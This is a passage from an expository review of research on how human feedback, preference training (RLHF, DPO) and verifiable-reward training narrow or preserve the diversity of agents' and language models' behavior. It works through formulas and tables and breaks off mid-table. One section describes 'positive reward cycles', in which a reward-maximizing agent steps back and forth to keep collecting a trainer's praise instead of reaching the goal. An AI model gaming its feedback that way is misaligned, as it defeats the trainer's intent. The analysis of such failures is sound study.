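MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, around this habit. They treat feedback as an estimate of the advantage of an action *a* in situation *s*:

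A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes the action and then follows its current policy. V is the average of Q over the actions the policy would choose. A positive advantage means that the action was better than the agent's usual behavior. COACH then changes the numbers that determine the policy, written θ, by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here f is the feedback, α sets the size of the step, π(s, a) is the probability of the action the agent took, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest.

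A hypothetical agent has one adjustable score for each of three actions and chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to its score. At first it chooses A half the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent. A and B are acceptable, and C is wrong. The agent takes C, and the trainer gives −1. With α = 1, which is larger than a designer would normally use, C's score falls by 0.8, A's rises by 0.5 and B's rises by 0.3. The second row of the table gives the new probabilities.

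| One step of learning | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before feedback | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Penalty for C, standard update | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Penalty for C, only C's score changes | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Praise for A, standard update | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Praise for A, only A's score changes | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Under the standard update, nearly all of the probability that C loses goes to A, which was already the most likely action. For their robot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant that adjusts action scores directly. In this simple case, it changes only the score of the action taken, so the probabilities of A and B stay in the ratio 5 to 3. The version of the algorithm therefore determines whether penalizing an error also narrows the learner's choice among acceptable actions. In both versions, praising A substantially lowers B's probability, even though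 nothing was wrong with B.

A COACH agent also doesn't change when the trainer gives no feedback, but here that can help preserve variety. If A and B are both worth 1 and C is worth 0, the advantage of A or B is 0.2 in the first row of the table and shrinks to zero as C disappears. A trainer whose feedback matches the advantage will therefore stop praising, and the agent will keep whatever mix of A and B it has by then. If the trainer kept praising every good action, a chance run of A's could gradually lead the agent to stop choosing B.

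Real trainers may not follow the advantage so closely. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave suboptimally under three types of feedback, including advantage feedback. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges under all three.

A policy can also become too narrow for feedback to widen again. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, used COACH to train agents to walk to a gold block in the game Minecraft. Sometimes an agent became "locked" into repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change this. They suspect the cause was mapping complex images directly to only three actions. The standard update may also contribute, because it hardly changes the probability of an action that is almost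 certain. With two actions and α = 1, one penalty cuts an action's probability from 50 to 27 percent, but from 99 to only 98.98 percent.

Deep COACH adds an entropy bonus that keeps action probabilities close to even, so that a few corrections can change which action ranks first. But it always performs the top-ranked action, because a trainer would find a random mixture hard to judge. An agent with probabilities of 34, 33 and 33 percent therefore does the same thing every time in a given situation. The entropy of its policy measures how easily a trainer can redirect it, but is a poor guide to how varied its behavior is.

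### Feedback as evidence that an action is right

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, treat each "right" or "wrong" from the trainer as fallible evidence about one action in one situation. Let r be the chance that a label is correct, and d the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. Then

P(action is good) = rᵈ / (rᵈ + (1 − r)ᵈ)

With r = 0.7, an action labeled "right" once gets 70 percent, one labeled "right" twice gets 84 percent, and one labeled "wrong" once gets 30 percent. An action with no labels gets 50 percent. The agent combines these percentages with what it has learned from the game's rewards, so in situations the trainer has never commented on, it explores as it would without a trainer.

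This formula allows several actions to be good at once. Griffith and colleagues then made the simplifying assumption that the trainer knows only one best action per situation and is trying to communicate it, so praise for one action counts against all the others. Suppose the only actions are A and B, and a trainer has called A "right" ten times and B five times. By the first formula, both are almost certainly good, and an agent with no other information would choose them about equally often. If only one can be best, A is 69 times as likely as B to be the best action, and the agent would choose A about 99 percent of the time, which would bring in still more labels for A.

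Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher. Where several actions were equally good, they added a small penalty to all but one, to leave a single best action. Because this penalty discouraged alternatives, the results can't show how the method affects diversity among acceptable actions.

Human teachers seem to be more tolerant. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 volunteers to judge the moves in recorded games of Pac-Man, then used the judgments to help agents learn, with the formula that scores each action separately. For comparison, they wrote a program that approved moves matching one strategy that always won and criticized all others. The table gives the average score over 1,000 games of learning.

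| Source of the judgments | First board | Second board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Program with one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would mean "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would mean "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

The agents played better when people taught them than when the program did. Cederborg and colleagues found that the program had criticized moves that belonged to other ways of winning, and they suggest that people helped more because they didn't discourage these moves. This fits the idea that a corrector who accepts only one answer does avoidable harm. However, the program also gave no feedback on situations its own strategy had never reached, so people may have helped partly by commenting on more of the game. The scores also don't measure how many ways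 of winning the agents learned.

The volunteers stayed silent about 30 percent of the time, so the meaning of silence matters. Some were told that silence would count as "no mistake." They were to approve a move only when sure it was the best, and could say nothing about moves that were merely reasonable. Their judgments were less useful than before. An agent that learns only from the button presses would miss this tacit approval of second-best moves, but a child who draws inferences from a teacher's silence might notice it.

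### Trainers who communicate and agents that maximize

Cederborg and colleagues cite a finding by Isbell and colleagues (2006) that people give more positive than negative reward, and stop giving positive reward once an agent appears to have learned. By contrast, the trainers of Deep COACH gave mostly negative feedback at first, then a smaller number of positive signals, and almost nothing by the end. But these trainers were two of the paper's authors and knew how the agent learned.

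People also use feedback buttons for purposes the designer didn't intend. Cederborg and colleagues describe work by Thomaz and Breazeal in which trainers used the channel for evaluating actions to motivate the learner, and did so less when they had a separate button for encouragement. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero, 2022) describes a similar finding by Ho and colleagues, that people use reward and punishment to communicate even when the agent they are teaching simply maximizes reward.

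This mismatch can send an agent into a loop. Suppose a trainer gives +2 whenever an agent steps toward a door and −1 whenever it steps back, meaning "that way" and "not that way". An agent that tries to maximize its total reward gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and can keep doing so for as long as the trainer keeps responding. Walking through the door would end the rewards. Such a loop is more likely to produce a net gain when the trainer praises more than they criticize. MacGlashan and colleagues call these patterns "positive reward cycles", and cite Ho and colleagues among those who have observed them.

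COACH avoids this problem if the trainer's feedback follows the advantage, because the penalty for stepping back would then be at least as large as any reward for returning. TAMER avoids it more simply, by choosing each action based only on the approval predicted for that action, not on later rewards.

Loops can have other causes, though. Arumugam and colleagues also trained agents with Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER that uses a neural network. Because people take time to react, the program spread each feedback signal over several recent actions. When the agent had turned left and then right, the periods covered by successive signals overlapped, and the agent ended up turning back and forth. Such an agent would still look more varied, as measured by its U-value, than one that walked straight to the goal.

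### Exploring under correction

Trainers differ greatly in how often they comment, and Harnack and colleagues used an automated teacher to test the effect of this. Agents had to reach a target with simulated robot arms that had two to seven joints. If a movement took the hand farther from the target, the teacher could tell the agent to undo it and try another. The researchers varied the chance of this guidance from 0 to 99 percent and later tested every agent without a teacher.

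No single rate of correction was best. With the seven-joint arm, near-constant correction was very harmful for much of training. When the fastest learners had cut their failure rate to 10 percent, agents with 99 percent guidance were failing about 81 percentage points more often than agents with none, while those with 20 or 30 percent guidance were failing about 3 points less often. Eventually even the most heavily corrected agents did slightly better than the uncorrected ones, but 50 percent guidance gave the best result. The pattern was nearly reversed with a different robot's four-joint arm, where frequent correction helped a great deal early on and was slightly harmful later.

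Harnack and colleagues suggest that frequent correction can make a task too easy, so the agent explores too little and rarely gets into the bad positions it will have to recover from on its own. This is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis because the experiment measured failures and positioning errors, not exploration.

For one of the two-joint arms, the researchers got good results by starting with no correction, then raising the rate to 50 percent and finally to 99 percent. Human trainers tend to do the opposite, correcting often at first and stopping as the agent improves.

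An agent can also keep exploring after its trainer stops giving corrections, if it is designed to. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration* (Scholten, Wout and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent whose trainer indicates only the direction in which to change an action, such as more or less force. The size of the change depends on the agent's uncertainty, so corrections have large effects early and smaller ones later. When the trainer gives no correction, the agent follows its own policy with some random variation.

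The program also learns to predict corrections. Scholten and colleagues warn that these predictions make the agent's experience less varied, which can make learning unstable, so they add random variation to the predictions too. They also have the agent keep ten versions of its policy and pick one at random for each attempt. This preserves good alternatives that could be lost by averaging the versions, which would be simpler. For example, if one version steers left around a tree and another steers right, their average would steer straight into it.

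*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence on exploration. Fifty people with no experience of the system each trained agents for ten minutes per game, moving a mouse pointer up and down a scale to give continuous feedback. The program added this feedback to the game's own rewards. In one game, the agent had to find treasure in a maze it could only partly see, and the researchers recorded how much of the maze the agent had seen by each step.

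After two minutes of feedback, the guided agents were uncovering the maze faster than agents that learned from the game's rewards alone. They stayed ahead during the first ten minutes, but by the end of training the unguided agents were exploring about as fast. So human feedback brought wide exploration sooner and apparently didn't suppress it later. But Zhang and colleagues made this comparison only with agents trained by the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, and lower-scoring trainers might have had a different effect.

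The guided agents also never went without feedback. While a person was giving feedback, the program learned to imitate it, and it supplied the imitated feedback for another ten minutes after the person stopped. It predicted feedback from the situation and the action alone, so its feedback couldn't become stricter or taper off as people's does.

The area an agent sees also does not measure the variety of its solutions, because an agent could uncover much of every maze using the same efficient method. Another study by Thomaz and Breazeal comes closer to measuring variety. According to Cederborg and colleagues, it found that human guidance made a learner's skills more focused but less diverse. Guidance here may include suggesting what to do next, which is closer to demonstration than to correction, so the suggestions may have caused the loss of variety.

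## Language models trained on human preferences

A person training a robot usually judges one action at a time, whereas raters who help train a language model more often compare two answers to the same request, so they may have to reject a good answer. Training on these choices often makes a model's outputs less varied. Researchers have traced part of this loss of variety to the mathematics of the training and part to the raters' tastes.

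Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the first controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned a base model, LLaMA 7B, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a copy of the fine-tuned model further with RLHF, using a reward model (a second model that predicts raters' choices) based on about 64,000 human comparisons. Differences between the two models therefore reflect RLHF alone.

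For each of 500 posts, Kirk and colleagues generated 16 summaries with each model. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were substantially less diverse. On some measures, even its summaries of different posts were more alike. But GPT-4 judged its summaries to be better, and it performed better on news articles, which were unlike its training data.

These measures covered good and bad summaries together, so some of the lost variety may not have mattered to readers. Kirk and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in diversity on their other task, following general instructions, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. The fine-tuned model for that task had learned from the outputs of a single OpenAI model, so it may have had little diversity to lose.

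### What the training objective favors

Training a model for reward alone would push it toward giving its highest-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, which they call the reference model. RLHF tries to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is the reference model's policy. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible policy is

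π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, and ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The formula holds because the whole objective equals −β × KL(π ‖ π*) plus a constant, so it is highest when π and π* are the same. DPO aims for the same policy.

Suppose a sentence could end with either of two synonyms, the reference model uses each half the time, and 60 percent of raters prefer the first. Reward models usually assume that

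P(raters prefer the first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

so a 60 percent preference corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405. With β = 0.1, the first synonym becomes exp(0.405 / 0.1), or about 58 times, as likely as the second. The model should use it about 98 percent of the time.

The penalty does little to prevent this. Moving from an even split to 98 percent raises the average reward by 0.196 but the penalty by only 0.061.

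*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the best policy would give the preferred one of two answers that are equally likely under the reference model.

| Raters who prefer the favorite | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
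| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

These figures describe where training would end if it ran long enough and the model could represent any policy. Real training stops sooner, so the figures indicate how strongly training pushes a model toward that endpoint but don't predict what a particular model will do.

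A strong pull toward the majority can be useful. If 80 percent of raters pick a correct answer and 20 percent pick a wrong one by mistake, a good model should give the correct answer every time, not 80 percent of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37 percent of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of it was probably random error. But the formula treats a majority preference between synonyms the same way as a majority judgment about facts.

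### Equal rewards and unequal ones

If two answers earn exactly the same reward, the objective does not change the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose answers A and B are good and earn the same reward, while C is wrong and earns 1 less. With β = 0.1, C almost disappears and A and B keep their original ratio, so the model makes fewer errors without losing diversity among its good answers.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this has a drawback, because a good answer that the reference model seldom gives will remain rare compared with other good answers, whatever the value of β. They use "mode collapse" to mean that a model's outputs concentrate on a few kinds when many would be acceptable. In their view, it results from optimizing the objective correctly, so a better training algorithm would only reach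 the narrow policy more reliably. Their remedy is to give larger rewards to good answers that are rare.

But two good answers will almost never get exactly the same average rating. Whether preference training preserves acceptable diversity therefore depends largely on small differences in reward, and on whether β is large enough to keep their effects small.

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity. This may sound odd, because without the penalty the best policy would be narrower still. Their point is that β controls two things at once. The penalty keeps the model close to what the reference model would write, and it also rewards a spread of answers. A developer who lowers β to let the model improve on the reference model gives up most of the reward for spread as well. They propose separate weights:

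average reward + w × entropy of π − β × cross-entropy of π and π_ref

The cross-entropy is high when the model writes text to which the reference model assigns low probability. Setting w = β gives the ordinary objective. With w = 1, the two synonyms would appear 60 and 40 percent of the time, matching the raters.

Slocum and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model by asking for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. After ordinary DPO, the model kept writing about a "Dr. Amelia", often with an ailing father. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 produced other characters but also strings of nonsense. The separate entropy weight produced similar variety with much less damage to the text. The best results came from values of w between β and 1, because quality fell when w was too high. They suspect that this drop was partly due to random error in the raters'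 choices, since a model that matches the raters' split also reproduces their mistakes.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that raters' small preferences consistently favor familiar text over equally good but less familiar text, a tendency it calls typicality bias. This fits older findings in psychology that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to believe what is easy to process.

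To measure familiarity, they used the probability that a base model gives to a text, since a base model learns to predict ordinary writing. They then treated the reward implied by raters' choices as

r(y) = true quality + α × log π_ref(y)

where α is the strength of the bias, and zero means none. To estimate α, they turned to HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating and tested whether the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

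When two answers were equally correct, the more typical one tended to get the higher rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher rating, which raises an even chance to about 59 percent. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness instead of holding it equal lowered α only to between 0.46 and 0.49.

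With β = 0.1, the objective raises the 59-to-41 odds in favor of the more typical answer to the tenth power. Training would therefore multiply the reference model's odds of giving that answer rather than its rival by about 33. The preference would matter little if the model simply reproduced it.

Zhang and colleagues also derive a general formula. Among equally good answers,

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)

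With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. If the reference model gives two one-word answers 60 and 40 percent of the time, the trained model would give them about 94 and 6 percent of the time. This exponent is much too high for longer answers, because α was estimated from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, the exponent would be closer to 1.06. Raters' preference for familiar text would still shift the odds between two such answers, but most of the difference would come from the reference model.

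Typicality may also be a proxy for real merits. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity or length, and those to which a base model assigns high probability may be better written. The regression adjusted only for correctness, so some of the estimated bias could be a sound preference for clear prose. A stronger test would remove the effect of typicality from the ratings, train a second model on the adjusted ratings, and compare the two models' diversity.

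Zhang and colleagues tested five base models on four preference datasets and found that the models gave the higher probability to the preferred answer in 52 to 62 percent of pairs. The paired answers were not matched for correctness, so these figures mix typicality with quality. Agreement was weakest, at 52 to 56 percent, in human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Kirk and colleagues trained their reward model on this kind of data, so typicality bias probably does not fully explain the loss of diversity they found.

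Even so, this is the most direct evidence that trainers can unintentionally narrow a learner's behavior. The researchers who rewarded Antonitis's rats and Schwartz's students had no preference among successful responses, and the learners narrowed their behavior by repeating what had worked. The HelpSteer raters apparently favored familiar answers, though nobody had asked them to.

### Asking for several answers at once

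Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, called Verbalized Sampling, that needs no further training. When they asked a model five times for a joke about coffee, it told the same joke each time. When they asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it gave five different ones. They explain that a model asked for one joke tends to give its most likely joke, while its most likely answer to a request for five is a varied set.

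The table gives average embedding-based diversity scores for several models. The numbers in parentheses are human ratings, from 1 to 4, of how different the outputs were, collected for one model per task.

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 11.4 (1.90) | 18.3 (2.07) | 21.9 (2.39) |
| Stories | 22.2 (2.74) | 29.6 (2.76) | 34.7 (3.06) |
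| Jokes | 30.0 (1.83) | 58.8 (2.93) | 62.5 (3.01) |

Verbalized Sampling multiplied the embedding scores by 1.6 to 2.1. However, asking for a list without probabilities produced most of that gain, from 59 percent for stories to 89 percent for jokes. Human ratings showed the same pattern for jokes. For stories, people saw almost no benefit from the list alone but a clear one from adding probabilities. Quality, as scored by another language model, fell slightly on all three tasks. Larger models gained more diversity than smaller ones.

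*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling, which asks for answers with their probabilities, to a prompt that just asks for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the possible answers to a set of simple questions under the plain prompt and 78 percent under the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. A small Llama model covered 92 and 89 percent. The benefit seems to come mainly from asking for many answers, though asking for probabilities helps on some creative tasks.

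Both versions of the remedy suggest that a model can often still produce the alternatives after preference training but is unlikely to give them first. Most users who ask once for a joke still get the usual one.

### Where the Olmo 3 models lost diversity

Fine-tuning can also reduce the diversity of a model's outputs, so it helps to look at each stage of training separately. The developers of Olmo 3 released versions of the model from each stage, which allowed Karouzos and colleagues to track the loss of diversity through training. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries, stories and contested questions. The versions come from three separate lines of training.

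- Think models reason step by step before they answer. Fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked answers from two AI models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The developers then applied DPO, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could check.
- Instruct models answer directly. They began as copies of the fine-tuned Think model and went through another round of fine-tuning, on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
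- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning or preference training.

The table shows the average change in semantic distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
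| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Preference training removed more than a third of the diversity that the Instruct models still had after fine-tuning. It removed far less from the Think models, whose diversity rose slightly on three mathematics and programming tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had less effect on the Think models because their answers were already much alike. When a model's answers are similar, the chosen and rejected answers in the training data are about equally likely, so comparing them changes the model less.

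Instruct lost less diversity during fine-tuning, which is surprising because it started from the narrowed Think version. Fine-tuning on the broader data recovered about 40 percent of the lost diversity on a typical task. The researchers attribute much of the difference between the model lines to the training examples, since two related teachers would have given the Think models a narrow range of answers to imitate. They can't be certain, because the lines differed in other ways too.

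The RL-Zero result is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity than it may seem, because these models changed little from the base model and so had little opportunity to become narrower. On a set of school mathematics problems, they got 50 to 61 percent right on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model, 80 percent for Instruct and 93 percent for Think.

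Much of the feedback in this case came from AI. AI models wrote the fine-tuning answers for the Think line, and GPT models judged some of the preference pairs for the Instruct line. Typicality bias in human raters therefore can't directly account for much of the loss, but AI raters may have a similar bias. Zhang and colleagues checked four datasets, including UltraFeedback, which contains GPT-4's judgments. Base models agreed with those judgments in 58 to 60 percent of pairs.

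### What the lost diversity consisted of

Real narrowing, rather than removal of errors, accounted for very little of the loss of diversity on one programming test, 38 percent on a second, and most of it on formatting instructions.

Even where the narrowing was real, the base model's acceptable answers often varied little to begin with. It gave about 1.7 distinct correct answers per problem, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models on most of the tasks with checkable answers. The Think line kept more diversity among correct answers than the Instruct line, even though it had lost more diversity during fine-tuning.

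The loss of diversity reduces the benefit of drawing several answers and taking the most common one. On the school mathematics problems, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by 0.4. The Think model was already right 93 percent of the time, so it had little room to improve, but voting also helps little when the 16 answers are nearly identical. On questions about common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

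Stories and contested questions have no correct answer that would distinguish errors from alternatives. The base model produced the equivalent of about 6.9 distinct stories per prompt, while the finished Think and Instruct models produced about 2.6. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories in more than 97 percent of comparisons with the base model's. A reader who wanted one story was probably better off with the finished models, but someone who wanted 16 different ideas was not.

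On a set of contested questions about values, the semantic distance between the Think models' answers fell by 78 percent. The answers had become similar in content and phrasing, but on a measure of agreement, they still contradicted one another more often than they agreed. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the models had stopped expressing minority views. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the contradictions reflect a range of opinions or mere inconsistency, and they don't claim to know which views were lost.

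They also tried making the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell, by as much as 32 percent on some tasks, and diversity did not recover. They conclude that changing how a model is used can't by itself restore the diversity that training has removed. But the experiment still drew answers one at a time, so it didn't test asking for several at once, a method whose success seems to conflict with their conclusion.

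### Fine-tuning that leaves a model too varied

Skobelev and colleagues show that fine-tuning can leave a model either less varied or more varied than the people it is meant to imitate, so the Think models' loss does not mean that fine-tuning always narrows a model. They measure collision probability, the chance that two answers to the same prompt coincide. The ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. The model repeats itself too much if R is above 1 and is too diverse if R is below 1.

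If people choose between two answers 60 to 40, two people picked at random will agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. If a model splits 90 to 10, two of its answers will match with probability 0.82 (its collision probability), and the ratio of that to the human figure is 1.58. A model that splits evenly has a ratio of 0.96, so it is slightly too diverse compared with people.

Training on a small sample can make a model's answers either less or more varied than people's. Suppose people split 60 to 40 between two answers, and one small sample produces a model that splits 80 to 20 while another produces one that splits 40 to 60. The models' average split matches people's, but their collision probabilities are 0.68 and 0.52, which average 0.60, compared with 0.52 for people. On average, then, the models repeat themselves more than people do. A starting model that spreads its answers more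 evenly than people do has the opposite effect, which may be stronger.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. The researchers then used human solutions to programming problems and measured how similar the programs were in structure. On this task, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning raised those below 1 and lowered those above it, bringing them closer to 1.

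Fine-tuning therefore differs fairly sharply from preference training. A model fine-tuned on enough text by people who use the first of two synonyms 60 percent of the time should learn to use it 60 percent of the time. Preference training on raters who split 60 to 40 in favor of that word would pull the same model toward using it 98 percent of the time, and adding raters would only make the estimate of the 60 percent more precise. Fine-tuning copies the diversity of its examples, so it narrows a model when the examples are narrow, as the Think line's probably were.

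### Alternatives that users can no longer request

A narrow default does less harm if users can still get other perspectives by asking. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests whether they can. It defines "default collapse" as a model's concentration on one perspective when the prompt doesn't call for any in particular, and "steerability" as the model's ability to adopt a different perspective when told to.

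Their questions describe everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposite cultural values. For example, one action might put a person's own wishes first and the other the group's. Because both actions are reasonable, any loss of one is a loss of acceptable diversity. The questions covered six pairs of values, and Dierking and colleagues trained separate copies of each model toward each side. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

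Fine-tuned models chose the favored side by default on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. They also did so on topics left out of training, such as work and family, and in free-form answers. This strong default was to be expected, since the training signal always favored one side.

The effect on steerability was less predictable. Before training, the models could readily answer from either side when instructed. As training continued, they increasingly gave the favored answer regardless of which side they were told to take. DPO and RLHF had the same effect, and for a given amount of training, it was stronger when the penalty for diverging from the reference model was weaker. Steerability declined more slowly in written answers, so some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words.

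A model might fail to follow such an instruction because it resists the view or can no longer match it to the right answer. Dierking and colleagues tested for the second problem by giving models a description of one side's values and asking which of the two actions expressed them. The models' ability to do this usually declined along with their steerability, and outright refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

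They then briefly fine-tuned the most heavily trained Llama models on recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to more than 90 percent, while the default stayed mostly in place. The recognition and steerability prompts had similar wording, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the format. But the speed of the recovery suggests that the models had retained some information about the opposing values.

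These experiments used far more one-sided training than an ordinary assistant receives, so they can't show how much steerability existing assistants have lost. They do show that such training can do more than make an alternative view unlikely. In a lightly trained model, one instruction is enough to bring back the other view, much as one remark might get the preschoolers exploring their toy again, but a heavily trained model may need more training before an instruction works.

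Dierking and colleagues also tried to prevent default collapse by letting the developer set how often each perspective should appear and penalizing the model for departing from that mix. In two preliminary tests, this method moved the mix on one pair of values closer to the target while reward training pushed the model to one side of another pair. Someone still has to choose the target, and an even split is as much a choice as any other.

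## Language models trained only on successes or only on mistakes

Preference training can amplify raters' tastes, but some feedback doesn't depend on taste. In mathematics, a program can compare a model's final answer with the known one and score it right or wrong. Researchers call training on such scores reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checker gives every correct solution the same score, however unusual the reasoning, so if a model stops producing some correct solutions, the cause is probably how it learns. Automatic checking also makes it easy to train a model only on its successes or only on its mistakes, which would be hard to do with pigeons or students.

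### Rewards alone and penalties alone

Zhu and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems. Reward-only training used only the correct answers, and penalty-only training used only the wrong ones. For comparison, the researchers also ran PPO and GRPO, two standard algorithms that learn from both.

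They then drew 256 answers to each test problem. The table gives the percentage of MATH test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in 1, 4, 16 or 256 attempts.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 96.9 |
| Reward-only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Penalty-only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 95.5 |
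| PPO | 76.6 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
| Both, with rewards cut to a tenth | 76.6 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 96.7 |

Reward-only training made the model much better on its first attempt, but nearly tripled the share of problems the model never solved in 256 attempts, from 3.1 to 8.8 percent. Penalty-only training never directly reinforced a correct answer, yet it did slightly better than reward-only training on the first attempt, and the model solved no fewer problems in 256 attempts than the base model. The model's entropy on test problems stayed close to the base model's under penalties and fell quickly under rewards, with PPO and GRPO in between.

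Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the mode that lets it reason at length before answering switched off. Penalty-only training raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 percent, almost the 94.5 percent it scores with the mode on. Reward-only training brought no improvement. The researchers conclude that penalties bring out abilities a model already has and teach it little that is new.

Smaller tests show the same pattern less clearly. Given 256 attempts at each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 14, the reward-only version solved 13, and the penalty-only version solved 16.

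These results show that penalty-only training preserved the model's ability to reach a solution. They are weaker evidence about acceptable diversity, because pass@k doesn't measure how much the solutions differ, and the entropy figures combine right and wrong answers.

### What one update does to the alternatives

To explain the difference, Zhu and colleagues worked out how one update changes a model's logits, the scores from which it computes the probability of each possible next token. Let s be the token that the model produced and v any other token, with probabilities π_s and π_v. The scores then change in proportion to these amounts:

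| The answer was | Score of token s | Score of any other token v |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | +π_s(1 − π_s) | −π_s π_v |
| Wrong | −π_s(1 − π_s) | +π_s π_v |

Rewarding an answer lowers the score of every token the model didn't produce, including tokens that would have led to another correct answer. Penalizing an answer raises those scores, and raises the most likely tokens' scores the most.

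Zhu and colleagues see three advantages in the penalty. First, it preserves the many acceptable tokens in a wrong answer, such as those that make it grammatical. The model usually gives these tokens a probability near one, so 1 − π_s is close to zero and the penalty barely changes their probabilities. Second, the probability taken from penalized tokens goes mainly to tokens that were already likely, whereas an entropy bonus would raise the probability of unlikely tokens just because they are unlikely. Third, the penalties stop once the model no longer makes mistakes.

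The second advantage also reduces acceptable diversity. If the most likely alternatives gain the most probability, the gap between a common correct answer and a rare one widens, as it did under the standard COACH update.

The last row of the results table shows Weighted-REINFORCE, a compromise that multiplies the rewards by 0.1 and leaves the penalties at full strength. The model still learns from its successes, but more weakly.

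### Common and rare responses

Whether a penalty raises entropy depends on which response is penalized. The example below applies Zhu and colleagues' formula to made-up probabilities and is not a published result. A model gives three responses with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.898. It then receives a single update with step size 1.

| Response that gets the feedback | Entropy after a reward | Entropy after a penalty |
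| --- | --- | --- |
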